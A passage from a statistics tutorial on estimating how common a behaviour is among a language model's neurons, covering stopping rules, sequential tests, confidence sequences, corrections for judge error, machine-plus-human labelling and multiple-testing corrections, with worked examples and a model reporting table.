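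The drawback of this rule is that the number of neurons to examine is unpredictable. At prevalence $p$, finding $k$ positives takes $k/p$ neurons on average, so ten positives take 200 neurons at 5% and 10,000 at 0.1%. Even at 5%, the number can easily be 100 or 300. A researcher with limited resources can also set a maximum, for example "ten positives or 400 neurons, whichever comes first". If the positives come first, the estimate is $(k-1)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of neurons examined. If the maximum comes first, the estimate is the share of examined neurons that are positive. This combined estimate is also unbiased.

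### Looking at the results along the way

Researchers often want to check the results as they go and stop when the answer seems clear, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated by how much in 1969, for data that follow binomial, normal and exponential distributions. Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, reports their figures for equally spaced looks at the data, each tested at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000.

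For neurons, five looks might mean testing after 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 labels whether the prevalence differs from 10%, and stopping at the first significant result. If the prevalence is exactly 10%, the researcher has roughly a one in seven chance of announcing a difference. Each look includes the data from earlier ones, so this chance is lower than it would be if the looks were independent.

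Clinical trials plan for repeated looks at the data by using a stricter significance threshold at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that in one scenario, testing at the 5% level at each of ten looks raises the overall false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level instead brings it back to 5%. He also insisted that the protocol state the number and timing of the looks.

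Lakens compares several ways to divide the allowance between three looks. The table gives the number that replaces 1.96 at each look, and the increase in sample size needed to keep the same margin of error if the study runs to the end.

| Method | First look | Second look | Third look | Extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.289 | 2.289 | 2.289 | 36% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 3.471 | 2.454 | 2.004 | 5% |
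| Haybittle–Peto | 3 | 3 | 1.975 | 2% |

O'Brien–Fleming or Haybittle–Peto boundaries would suit most prevalence studies, because a researcher loses little statistical power by checking interim results and can still stop early if they are extreme. Pocock boundaries make early stopping easier. In Lakens's example, with two looks and 90% power, the Pocock design has a maximum sample 10% larger than a fixed design's, but uses 22% fewer observations on average if the effect is as large as planned.

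In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets added a method that doesn't require a fixed number of looks, as long as the data collected so far don't influence when the researcher looks. The method is useful when labels arrive in uneven batches. These corrections don't remove bias from the plain share. A study that stops early because the share is high will tend to report too high a share, so its corrected interval is a better guide than the single percentage.

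### Deciding between two values

When the question is only whether a behaviour is rare or common, the investigator can keep sampling neurons until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the two. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) gives a stopping rule for such choices, with error risks set by the investigator. According to Lakens, Wald first submitted his findings in a restricted report during the war because the savings in observations were thought useful enough to keep from the enemy.

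To choose between a prevalence of $p_0$ and a higher one, $p_1$, the researcher keeps a running ratio of how well the two values predict the labels. After $t$ neurons with $x$ positives it is

$$L_t=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-x}$$

If $a$ is the acceptable risk of wrongly choosing $p_1$ and $b$ the acceptable risk of wrongly choosing $p_0$, the researcher chooses $p_1$ when the likelihood ratio of $p_1$ to $p_0$ reaches $(1-b)/a$ and $p_0$ when it falls to $b/(1-a)$. With $p_0$ at 5%, $p_1$ at 10% and both risks at 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19. Each sampled neuron that shows the behaviour doubles the ratio, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.947.

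The test needs about 160 neurons on average if the prevalence is 5% and about 130 if it is 10%. A fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 290. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when the true prevalence is one of these two values. If the prevalence is in between, at about 7%, the test needs about 230 neurons on average and sometimes far more.

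Wald's test determines which of two prevalence values fits the data better. It doesn't estimate the prevalence, so it suits a decision such as whether a behaviour is common enough to justify a larger study.

### Intervals that hold at every look

A *confidence sequence* gives a new interval after every label, and in 95% of studies every interval contains the true prevalence. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, derived one for yes-or-no labels from a finite list.

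They start with a "prior", a set of weights on every possible number of positives $M$ in the population of $N$ neurons, and update it as labels arrive. For the true $M$, the ratio of its original weight to its updated weight behaves like a player's winnings in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current one. Such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher keeps every $M$ whose ratio is below 20. With equal prior weights, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest for someone who has no idea of the truth, a little algebra reduces the rule to keeping every $M$ for which

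$$\frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{t-x}}{\binom{N}{t}}>\frac{0.05}{t+1}$$

The left side is the hypergeometric probability of finding $x$ positives in $t$ draws. Dividing 0.05 by $t+1$ makes the rule harder to fail as the number of looks at the data grows.

The guarantee holds for any prior that gives every possible value of $M$ some weight, provided the researcher chooses it before seeing data. A more accurate prior gives a narrower interval, but the interval is valid either way. Once the whole list has labels, the interval shrinks to a single number, so the method suits a small layer. In the paper's example of a poll, 650 of 1,000 people prefer one candidate, and in a typical run the pollster could identify the majority's choice after 123 calls.

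*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) gives a construction that is always tighter than the one above. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) uses confidence sequences for audits in which items have unequal chances of selection, as neurons do when a researcher oversamples promising ones.

### One sequence of labels under different rules

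Suppose a researcher working through the list for Llama 3.1 8B wants to know whether more than 5% of the model's neurons are code neurons. The first 14 positives are neurons 7, 19, 22, 41, 48, 60, 63, 77, 92, 98, 109, 121, 126 and 133. Positives continue at about the same rate, and the 30th is neuron 300.

| Neurons labelled | Positives | Wilson interval, valid for one planned look | Confidence sequence, valid at every look |
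|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 4.7% to 20.1% | 1.9% to 27.0% |
| 133 | 14 | 6.4% to 16.9% | 3.8% to 21.6% |
| 300 | 30 | 7.1% to 13.9% | 5.02% to 17.1% |

Wald's test of 5% against 10% stops at neuron 133, where the likelihood ratio reaches 26, above the required 19. At neuron 126 it was 18.2. The confidence sequence doesn't exclude 5% until neuron 300. It needs more than twice as many neurons because it must rule out 5% without assuming a specific alternative, but it also gives a range for the prevalence.

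A researcher who recalculates the Wilson interval after every label would conclude that the prevalence is above 5% at neuron 63, when the seventh positive raises the lower limit to 5.5%. This conclusion agrees with the others, but a researcher using this method would also reach it far too often when the prevalence is exactly 5%. Someone who had planned to use inverse sampling and stop at the tenth positive would stop at neuron 98 and report 9/97, or 9.3%. An exact interval combines the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for 10 of 98 with the upper limit for 9 of 97, and runs from about 5% to 17%.

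At 300 neurons, the confidence sequence is nearly twice as wide as the Wilson interval, and matching the Wilson interval's width would take roughly three times as many labels. A researcher who knows how many labels they can collect and only wants a percentage should therefore fix the sample size. The wider confidence sequence is worth using when the number of labels is uncertain or when someone will inevitably watch the running total.

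### Equal effort for every neuron

The researcher also has to decide when to stop inspecting each neuron, and this decision can introduce the same bias. Suppose 10% of the neurons in each of two layers respond to Finnish, and each of these neurons fires on average once in 10 million tokens. If the researcher records 5 million tokens for the first layer and 20 million for the second, more of the Finnish neurons will look dead in the first, and the prevalence will appear to be 3.9% there and 8.6% in the second.

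The time a judge spends on each neuron also affects the count. If a judge has a 30% chance in each minute of finding the rule behind a neuron, the chance of finding it is 51% after two minutes and 88% after six. A judge who spends longer on neurons that look promising, or on layers thought to be interesting, will find more positives there. More searching can also lower the count if the test requires that nothing contradict the rule. So a comparison is fair only if every neuron gets the same texts and the same time limit.

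Chen's study compared scores on unequal material. The commercial model Jev scored an average of 0.478 when predicting the activations of 49 autoencoder features on the passages stored on Neuronpedia, but 0.331 on passages that Chen cut from ordinary text. The stored passages were 17 tokens long and mostly showed the feature firing, while the new ones were 64 tokens long and half of them were random. Chen concluded that the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of where the feature fires in the passage.

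A judge can safely stop early on a neuron when the remaining passages can't change its label. The written rule for code neurons requires at least 32 of 40 passages to be code, so a judge who has marked nine passages "not code" can stop and record a "no". Stopping after five such marks because the neuron seems unlikely to qualify changes the test, since the neuron could still reach 32.

### From 40 neurons to 400

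Many studies start with a small pilot and expand if the results look interesting. Chen handled this well when comparing Jev with GPT-4's simulator on GPT-2 XL neurons. In a pilot of 40 neurons, Jev's average score was 0.025 higher, with a p-value of 0.27, which is no evidence of a difference.

Before extending the study to 400 neurons, Chen wrote down the measure, the test and the wording of three possible outcomes. Chen also committed to making no exclusions, keeping the same scoring scale for Jev and combining the passages in the same way. Jev then scored higher on 256 of the 400 neurons (p ≈ 0.00000002), and Chen reported the prewritten outcome, "significantly higher". In a follow-up, also planned in advance, Chen left out the 40 pilot neurons, and Jev scored higher on 232 of the remaining 360.

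Looking at the pilot first was an unplanned interim analysis. Testing twice at the 5% level can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 10%, so a final p-value of 0.04 would have been doubtful. The actual p-value survives any correction. When the scores compared only the ranking of activations, GPT-4 did slightly better than a version of Jev with a coarser scale. The plan had described this unfavourable outcome in advance, so Chen had to report it. Chen promises to release the written plans when the paper is published, so readers cannot check them yet. The study compares two scorers, but a prevalence study could use the same procedure.

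Pilot neurons can count towards the final sample if they came from the same random list and the same judges labelled them under the final rule. Practice neurons don't qualify, because the researcher adjusted the rule to fit them.

Abandoning a study when its pilot finds few positives also biases the estimate upward. Suppose the prevalence is 10%, and a researcher labels 40 neurons as a pilot and continues only if at least three are positive. Among the studies that continue, the pilot share averages 11.7%. If the final sample has 400 neurons including the pilot, the estimate averages 10.2%, a negligible bias. If it has only 80, the estimate averages 10.9%. The researcher can decide in advance to continue whatever the pilot finds, or report the result with and without the pilot, as Chen did.

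### Whether the stopping rule should matter at all

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the premise of this section. In 1963, Edwards, Lindman and Savage called stopping rules irrelevant to interpreting data, and approved of collecting data until one "runs out of time, money, or patience". Rouder (2014) defends the same position and quotes earlier statements of it.

Suppose a researcher finds six positives among 100 neurons. The probability of this result is proportional to $p^6(1-p)^{94}$ whether the researcher fixed the sample size at 100 or planned to stop at the sixth positive. Only a constant factor that doesn't involve $p$ differs. A Bayesian multiplies this expression by a prior distribution for $p$ and rescales the result, so the constant cancels and the conclusion is the same. The unbiased estimate, however, is 6/100 (6.0%) for the fixed sample size and 5/99 (5.1%) for stopping at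 the sixth positive. Maurice Bartlett gave these figures in a discussion published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, although he considered unbiasedness unimportant.

In the same discussion, Leonard Savage used an example to answer the fear that a determined researcher could prove anything by continuing long enough. An urn holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to prove that it is mostly red draws balls with replacement until the evidence favours red by more than 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so they need to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is really mostly black, the chance that they never succeed, however long they draw, is 26/27. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, make the same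 point about tests, that a researcher who waits for evidence favouring a false hypothesis will probably never get it.

Peter Armitage criticised Bayesian methods because their conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule. If someone deliberately stopped once the results were far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He added that a researcher who keeps sampling can push the hypothesis of no effect far into the tail of the posterior distribution. Savage conceded that when the true value is only slightly negative, a persistent researcher is almost sure to convince others that it is positive. But those others had assumed from the start that a value so close to zero was unlikely. David Cox replied that this assumption partly prejudges the question.

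In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a 1963 review of Armitage's book, Anscombe sided with the Bayesians on how to interpret data. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) gives the frequentist answer that the stopping rule matters because it changes the probability that a persistent experimenter finds evidence against a true hypothesis.

The first-positive rule shows how much the Bayesian estimate depends on the prior. With a prior that treats every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the estimate after stopping at neuron $n$ is $2/(n+2)$. If the true prevalence is 5%, this averages 18.6%, which is worse than the naive estimate. A prior centred on 5%, given the same weight as 20 labelled neurons, brings the average down to 5.9%. A Bayesian could fairly object that the first prior poorly describes what anyone believes about neurons, but readers who don't share the second prior have no reason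 to accept the estimate based on it.

Gelman (2014), in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, accepts the Bayesian argument under two conditions. The model must allow for change over time if the stopping point depends on the data, and any check of the model against simulated data must apply the real stopping rule to those data. Shuffling the neurons removes trends in the neurons, but judges can still become stricter or more generous as they work. Gelman adds that problems arise when people combine a Bayesian analysis with a non-Bayesian decision, such as stopping when a 95% interval excludes zero. The argument also assumes that the researcher reports all the labels, and it does not justify drawing a new sample after a disappointing one.

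The Bayesian and frequentist sides are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build their confidence sequence from a Bayesian prior and posterior, yet its guarantee is frequentist, and Savage's urn relies on the same limit on how often a false hypothesis can appear well supported. For a published prevalence, the frequentist guarantee seems safer, since readers will have different priors. If the paper also gives the stopping rule and the labels in the order they were made, a Bayesian reader can analyse the labels with any prior.

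## Calculating and reporting the prevalence

Once inspection has ended as planned, the researcher uses the labels to calculate a percentage. In an invented example, a researcher wants to know what percentage of a model's MLP neurons fire mainly on program code. The model has 24 layers of 8,000 MLP neurons, or 192,000 in total. The researcher divided the layers into three strata, drew 200 neurons at random from each stratum, and examined all 600.

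### Weighting the strata

| Stratum | Neurons | Examined | Positive | Share positive | Weight | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 32,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1/6 | 5.0% |
| Middle layers | 128,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2/3 | 6.7% |
| Late layers | 32,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 1/6 | 3.3% |
| Whole model | 192,000 | 600 | 120 | | 1 | 15.0% |

The raw share of positives is 120/600, or 20%. This overstates the prevalence, because the early layers have the highest share of code neurons and supply a third of the sample but only a sixth of the model. The weighted prevalence uses each stratum's share of the model, $W_h$, instead of its share of the sample:

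$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h=\frac{1}{6}\times 30\%+\frac{2}{3}\times 10\%+\frac{1}{6}\times 20\%=15\%$$

Counting neurons gives the same answer. Each positive in the early or late layers represents 160 neurons and each positive in the middle layers represents 640, so the estimated total is 9,600 + 12,800 + 6,400 = 28,800 code neurons.

For the margin of error, the researcher adds up the variances of the three strata, with the weights squared:

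$$\frac{1}{36}\cdot\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{200}+\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{200}+\frac{1}{36}\cdot\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{200}=0.000251$$

The square root is 1.59 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 3.1 points. The estimated prevalence is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 18%, or roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons.

Four fifths of that variance comes from the middle layers. Drawing 100, 400 and 100 neurons instead, in proportion to the strata's sizes, would have reduced the margin to 2.8 points, but it would have widened the margin for the early layers alone from 6.3 points to 9. An equal division is reasonable when the paper will describe the strata separately.

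If none of the neurons sampled from a stratum show the behaviour, the formula gives that stratum a variance of zero, and the researcher should instead report an upper limit on its prevalence.

### Correcting for the judges' mistakes

The 15% estimates the share of neurons that these judges would label "yes" if they labelled the whole model. To estimate the share that really shows the behaviour, the researcher needs to know how often the judges are wrong. *Sensitivity* ($\mathrm{Se}$) is the share of real code neurons that the judges label "yes". *Specificity* ($\mathrm{Sp}$) is the share of other neurons that they label "no", so $1-\mathrm{Sp}$ is the false-positive rate.

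If the true prevalence is $p$, the share of "yes" labels $a$ consists of the code neurons that the judges find and the other neurons that they wrongly accept:

$$a=\mathrm{Se}\,p+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p=\frac{a+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the study's 15% becomes

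$$\frac{0.15+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.10}{0.85}=11.8\%$$

This corresponds to about 22,590 real code neurons. The judges would correctly accept 20,330 of them and wrongly accept 8,470 of the other 169,410 neurons, which adds up to the 28,800 above.

The denominator, Youden's $J$, measures how well the judges separate neurons with the behaviour from those without it. It is 1 for perfect judges and 0 when sensitivity equals the false-positive rate. The formula fails at 0 because, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, a "yes" is then equally likely whether or not the case is real.

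Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the raw share is too high when the true value is below

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{Sp}}{(1-\mathrm{Sp})+(1-\mathrm{Se})}$$

and too low above it. For the judges here the threshold is one third. The correction therefore barely changes the early layers, where 30% becomes 29.4%, but it reduces the middle layers from 10% to 5.9%.

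The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for every group of neurons in the estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its correction, which applied the same two error rates to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers. The assumption could easily be false for neurons. If the false-positive rate is 8% in the middle layers and 5% elsewhere, the corrected prevalence for the whole model is 9.5%, not 11.8%.

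### What the correction adds to the uncertainty

Even if the researcher knows the error rates exactly, the correction divides the margin of error by $J$, so 3.1 points become 3.7. In practice the error rates are estimates too. They come from a reference set, neurons for which the researcher has both the judges' labels and labels that everyone accepts as correct. With $m_1$ true positives and $m_0$ true negatives in that set, and $V$ for the variance of the uncorrected estimate, the variance of the corrected one is approximately

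$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[V+(1-p)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

With 100 neurons of each kind, the margin grows to 5.8 points. Most of the added uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, because most neurons are negatives. Lee and colleagues derive a better split of the reference set, here about four negatives for every positive. With 160 negatives and 40 positives, the margin is 5.2 points, and the corrected prevalence is 11.8%, with an interval of about 7% to 17%.

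*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common intervals omit this uncertainty because they treat the error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for estimated rates, but it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. A *bootstrap* is a practical alternative. The researcher draws 200 labels with replacement from each stratum's 200, resamples the reference set in the same way, and recalculates the corrected prevalence. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a version of this method for GPT-5.4, which had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Resampling the error rates matters here because three mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere between about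 1% and 9%.

Suppose a panel of experts makes the reference labels specially for the study, with more time and more text per neuron. At a prevalence of 11.8%, the panel would have to examine about 340 random neurons to find 40 positives. Those 340 labels alone would estimate the prevalence to within 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the corrected estimate. For labels made by people, the correction is therefore most useful when the error rates are already available, for instance from an earlier study with the same rule and the same judges.

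### How false positives swamp a rare behaviour

False positives can greatly inflate the estimated prevalence of a rare behaviour, as with the earlier count based on automatic descriptions. If only 1% of the 192,000 neurons show the behaviour, judges with the same error rates would report 5.85%, and about 85% of their positives would be wrong.

In principle the correction recovers the 1%, but the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity:

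| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence from an observed 5.85% |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.2% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.2% |

As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. That is sensible for a point estimate, but a reader shouldn't take the zero as evidence that the behaviour is absent.

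Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 true negatives. Anyone with that many reliable labels could estimate the prevalence directly to within about 0.2 points and ignore the less reliable judges. For a rare behaviour, preventing false positives is usually better than subtracting them afterwards. For example, a second judge can recheck every "yes". The recheck must follow a written rule, and the researcher should measure the error rates of the whole procedure.

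Low sensitivity can also produce a count of zero, which no formula can correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. It caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. Sensitivity still affects the upper limit on prevalence. If judges with a sensitivity of 20% find no positives in 300 neurons, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the share of "yes" labels, but the prevalence could be as high as 5%.

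### Combining machine labels with human checks

A language model can apply the labelling rule to all 192,000 neurons. This removes sampling error, but the machine's mistakes remain. To correct them, people label a random sample of neurons and measure how far the machine is off on average. With machine labels $f_i$ for all $N$ neurons and human labels $y_j$ for a random sample $S$ of $n$ neurons, the *difference estimator* is

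$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(f_j-y_j)$$

Survey statisticians have long used this estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and credits the survey literature for the version that estimates an average. The method requires no assumption about the machine's accuracy, but the machine's labels must not depend on the human labels used for checking, so anyone refining the machine's instructions should use practice neurons.

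Suppose the machine labels 22% of all neurons positive. In a random sample of 400 neurons that people have checked, it misses 4 positives and labels 20 negatives as positive. The 22% is therefore too high by $(20-4)/400=4$ percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 18%.

The margin of error depends on how much $f_j-y_j$ varies. This difference is 1 for 5% of the checked neurons, −1 for 1% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $0.06-0.04^2=0.0584$, and the margin is

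$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0584}{400}}=2.4\text{ points}$$

If the researcher used only the 400 human labels, the margin would be 3.8 points. Reducing it to 2.4 would take about 1,010 human labels.

The gain comes from using the machine's labels to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 80 of the 400 neurons, or 20%, are positive by the human labels, and that the machine makes the same 4 misses and 20 false positives. It then labels 96 of the 400, or 24%, positive. Since it labels only 22% of the whole model's neurons positive, the sample seems to contain slightly too many code neurons. The difference estimator corrects for this and still gives 18%, while the human labels alone give 20%.

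A less accurate machine may not help. Suppose it again labels 22% of the model's neurons positive, but among the 400 neurons with human labels it misses 12 positives and wrongly labels 44 others positive. The estimate is $22-8=14\%$, with a margin of 3.6 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of 3.4 points, so using the machine labels this way brings no gain.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the machine labels a weight $\lambda$:

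$$\hat p_\lambda=\bar y+\lambda\,(F-\bar f)$$

Here $\bar y$ and $\bar f$ are the human and machine shares among the checked neurons, and $F$ is the machine's share for the whole model. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the difference estimator, and $\lambda=0$ ignores the machine. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the machine is biased. When the machine has labelled every neuron, the best weight for yes-or-no labels is easy to calculate. It is the share of the machine's positives that people confirm, minus the share of its negatives that people call positive. If the less accurate machine labelled 88 of the 400 neurons positive, the weight is

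$$\lambda=\frac{44}{88}-\frac{12}{312}=0.46$$

and the margin falls to 2.8 points, better than the human labels alone. In practice the researcher estimates $\lambda$ from the checked neurons, which causes only a slight bias in a sample this large.

The researcher could also use the 400 checked neurons as the reference set for a Rogan-Gladen correction. If the checked sample has the same share of machine positives as the whole model, every method gives the same estimate, and only the margins differ:

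| Method (margin in percentage points) | 4 misses, 20 false positives | 12 misses, 44 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated prevalence | 18% | 14% |
| 400 human labels alone | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Difference estimator ($\lambda=1$) | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Best $\lambda$ | 2.2 | 2.8 |

This fits the finding of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), who prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered estimates have a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

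Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen, because it can remain valid when the checked items are not typical of the whole. Suppose the true prevalence is 10% and the machine has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it labels 13.5% of neurons positive. If half of the checked neurons are code neurons, the machine labels 47.5% of the checked set positive, which is 2.5 points too low. The difference estimator then adds 2.5 points to 13.5% and gives 16%, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives 10%. This is a good argument for using Rogan-Gladen with an old reference set. It matters less for neurons, because anyone with the shuffled list can check a random sample, and then the difference estimator is safe and more precise.

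All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. The 18% is an estimate of what the human judges would find if they labelled every neuron. If those judges have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the 18% to 15.3%.

With the best $\lambda$, the number of human labels needed for a given margin falls by the squared correlation between human and machine labels, which is 67% for the more accurate machine and 30% for the other. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas and an R package, pppower, for planning a hypothesis test. If the behaviour is rare, though, the checked sample may contain no machine mistakes, and the estimated margin is then zero or close to it. Even with no misses in 400 random neurons, the machine could still be missing the behaviour in up to about 0.75% of the model's neurons.

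### Comparing layers or models

In the stratified study, 30% of early neurons (interval 24% to 37%) and 20% of late ones (15% to 26%) are positive. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the layers differ. The interval for the difference, 10 plus or minus 8.4 percentage points, excludes zero.

If the same neurons exist in both models, as in a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the researcher can compare prevalence much more precisely by labelling the same sample of neurons in each. Suppose that of 400 neurons, 56 are code neurons in both versions, 4 only in the base model and 24 only in the tuned one. The prevalence rises from 15% to 20%. Because the two sets of labels mostly agree, the margin of error for this difference is only 2.5 points, compared with 5.3 for two independent samples with the same percentages. Pairing doesn't help with models trained from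 different random seeds, because neuron 500 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in the other.

Labelling errors also affect comparisons between groups. If the judges are equally accurate in both groups, their errors multiply the difference by $J$, which shrinks it without changing its direction. If they are less accurate in one group, their errors can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 10% of neurons are code neurons in both the early and the late layers, and that the judges' sensitivity is 90% in both. If their specificity is 95% in the early layers but 90% in the late ones, they will report 13.5% and 18%. Correcting both figures with the early layers' error rates gives 10% and 15.3%, which widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 5.3.

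Fiedler (2026) studied this problem for comparisons of language models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The bias from sharing one set of error rates between models is proportional to $1/J$, so it is worst for poor judges. In simulations with a poor judge whose $J$ differed by 0.3 between the two models, the comparison corrected with shared error rates was worse than the raw one. On real data, one judge grading biology answers had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the biology comparisons, sharing the error rates produced a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive.

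Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If that interval is far from zero, the models can't share error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that they can, because a small reference set produces a wide interval. For neurons, the simplest solution is to check a random sample in each layer band or model and apply the difference estimator to each.

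### Testing many behaviours

Three strata allow three comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false positive. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.67% here. The difference between early and middle layers has a p-value below one in a million, and the difference between middle and late layers has a p-value of about 0.5%, so both are significant. The difference between early and late layers has a p-value of about 2%, which would be significant if it were the only planned comparison but is above the corrected threshold.

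The problem grows when a researcher tests the same neurons for many behaviours. If 20 behaviours are equally common in early and late layers, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%$$

Bonferroni lowers this chance to about 5% by requiring a p-value of 0.25%, but it can miss many real differences. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings, instead of the chance of any false finding. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

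$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$ findings. With p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts four differences. Bonferroni accepts two. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search that someone will follow up. Bonferroni is the safer choice when a single false claim would be costly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous example from neuroscience of what happens without a correction for multiple tests. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many small regions without the correction and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. It compares activations with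 the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences and finds individual correlations with p-values below 5%. A correction would probably remove these correlations, but it would not remove every false finding, because a large effect can also appear in a randomised network. The paper therefore recommends using such networks as a control.

Selection also distorts the percentages. Suppose 20 unrelated behaviours each have a prevalence of 10%, and a researcher labels 300 neurons for all of them but publishes only the highest percentage in the sample. That percentage will average about 13%, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for the selection. Publishing all 20 percentages avoids this problem. If the paper needs to focus on one behaviour, the researcher can estimate its prevalence again from the next 300 neurons on the shuffled list.

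### A sentence and a table for the paper

The report of the stratified study needs a few more facts. Nine of the 600 neurons were undecided, and the calculation so far has counted them as negative. The error rates come from an earlier study in which the same judges, using the same rule, labelled 36 of 40 true code neurons and 152 of 160 others correctly. A usable report might read:

> We estimate that 15% of the model's 192,000 MLP neurons (95% confidence interval 12% to 18%) fire mainly on program code. We used the rule in Appendix A and 20 million tokens of web text and code. We drew 200 neurons at random from each of three bands of layers and weighted each band by its size. We fixed the sample size in advance. The denominator includes dead neurons and nine undecided neurons. If all nine showed the behaviour, the estimate would rise to 16%. Correcting for our judges' error rates gives 12%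 (7% to 17%).

The table of counts lets readers repeat the calculation or make different choices:

| | Early | Middle | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 0–3 | 4–19 | 20–23 | 24 layers |
| Neurons in the model | 32,000 | 128,000 | 32,000 | 192,000 |
| Drawn | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| No, live | 122 | 176 | 157 | 455 |
| No, dead | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
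| Undecided | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Readers who prefer to use only live neurons as the denominator can calculate a prevalence of 15.3% from this table. The row of zeros is worth printing because readers otherwise couldn't tell whether the study had no absent neurons or left them out. If any neurons were absent, the sentence should also include the worst-case bounds. The paper should also give the judges' agreement counts, the numbers used to calculate the error rates, and a file with every label in the order it was made.

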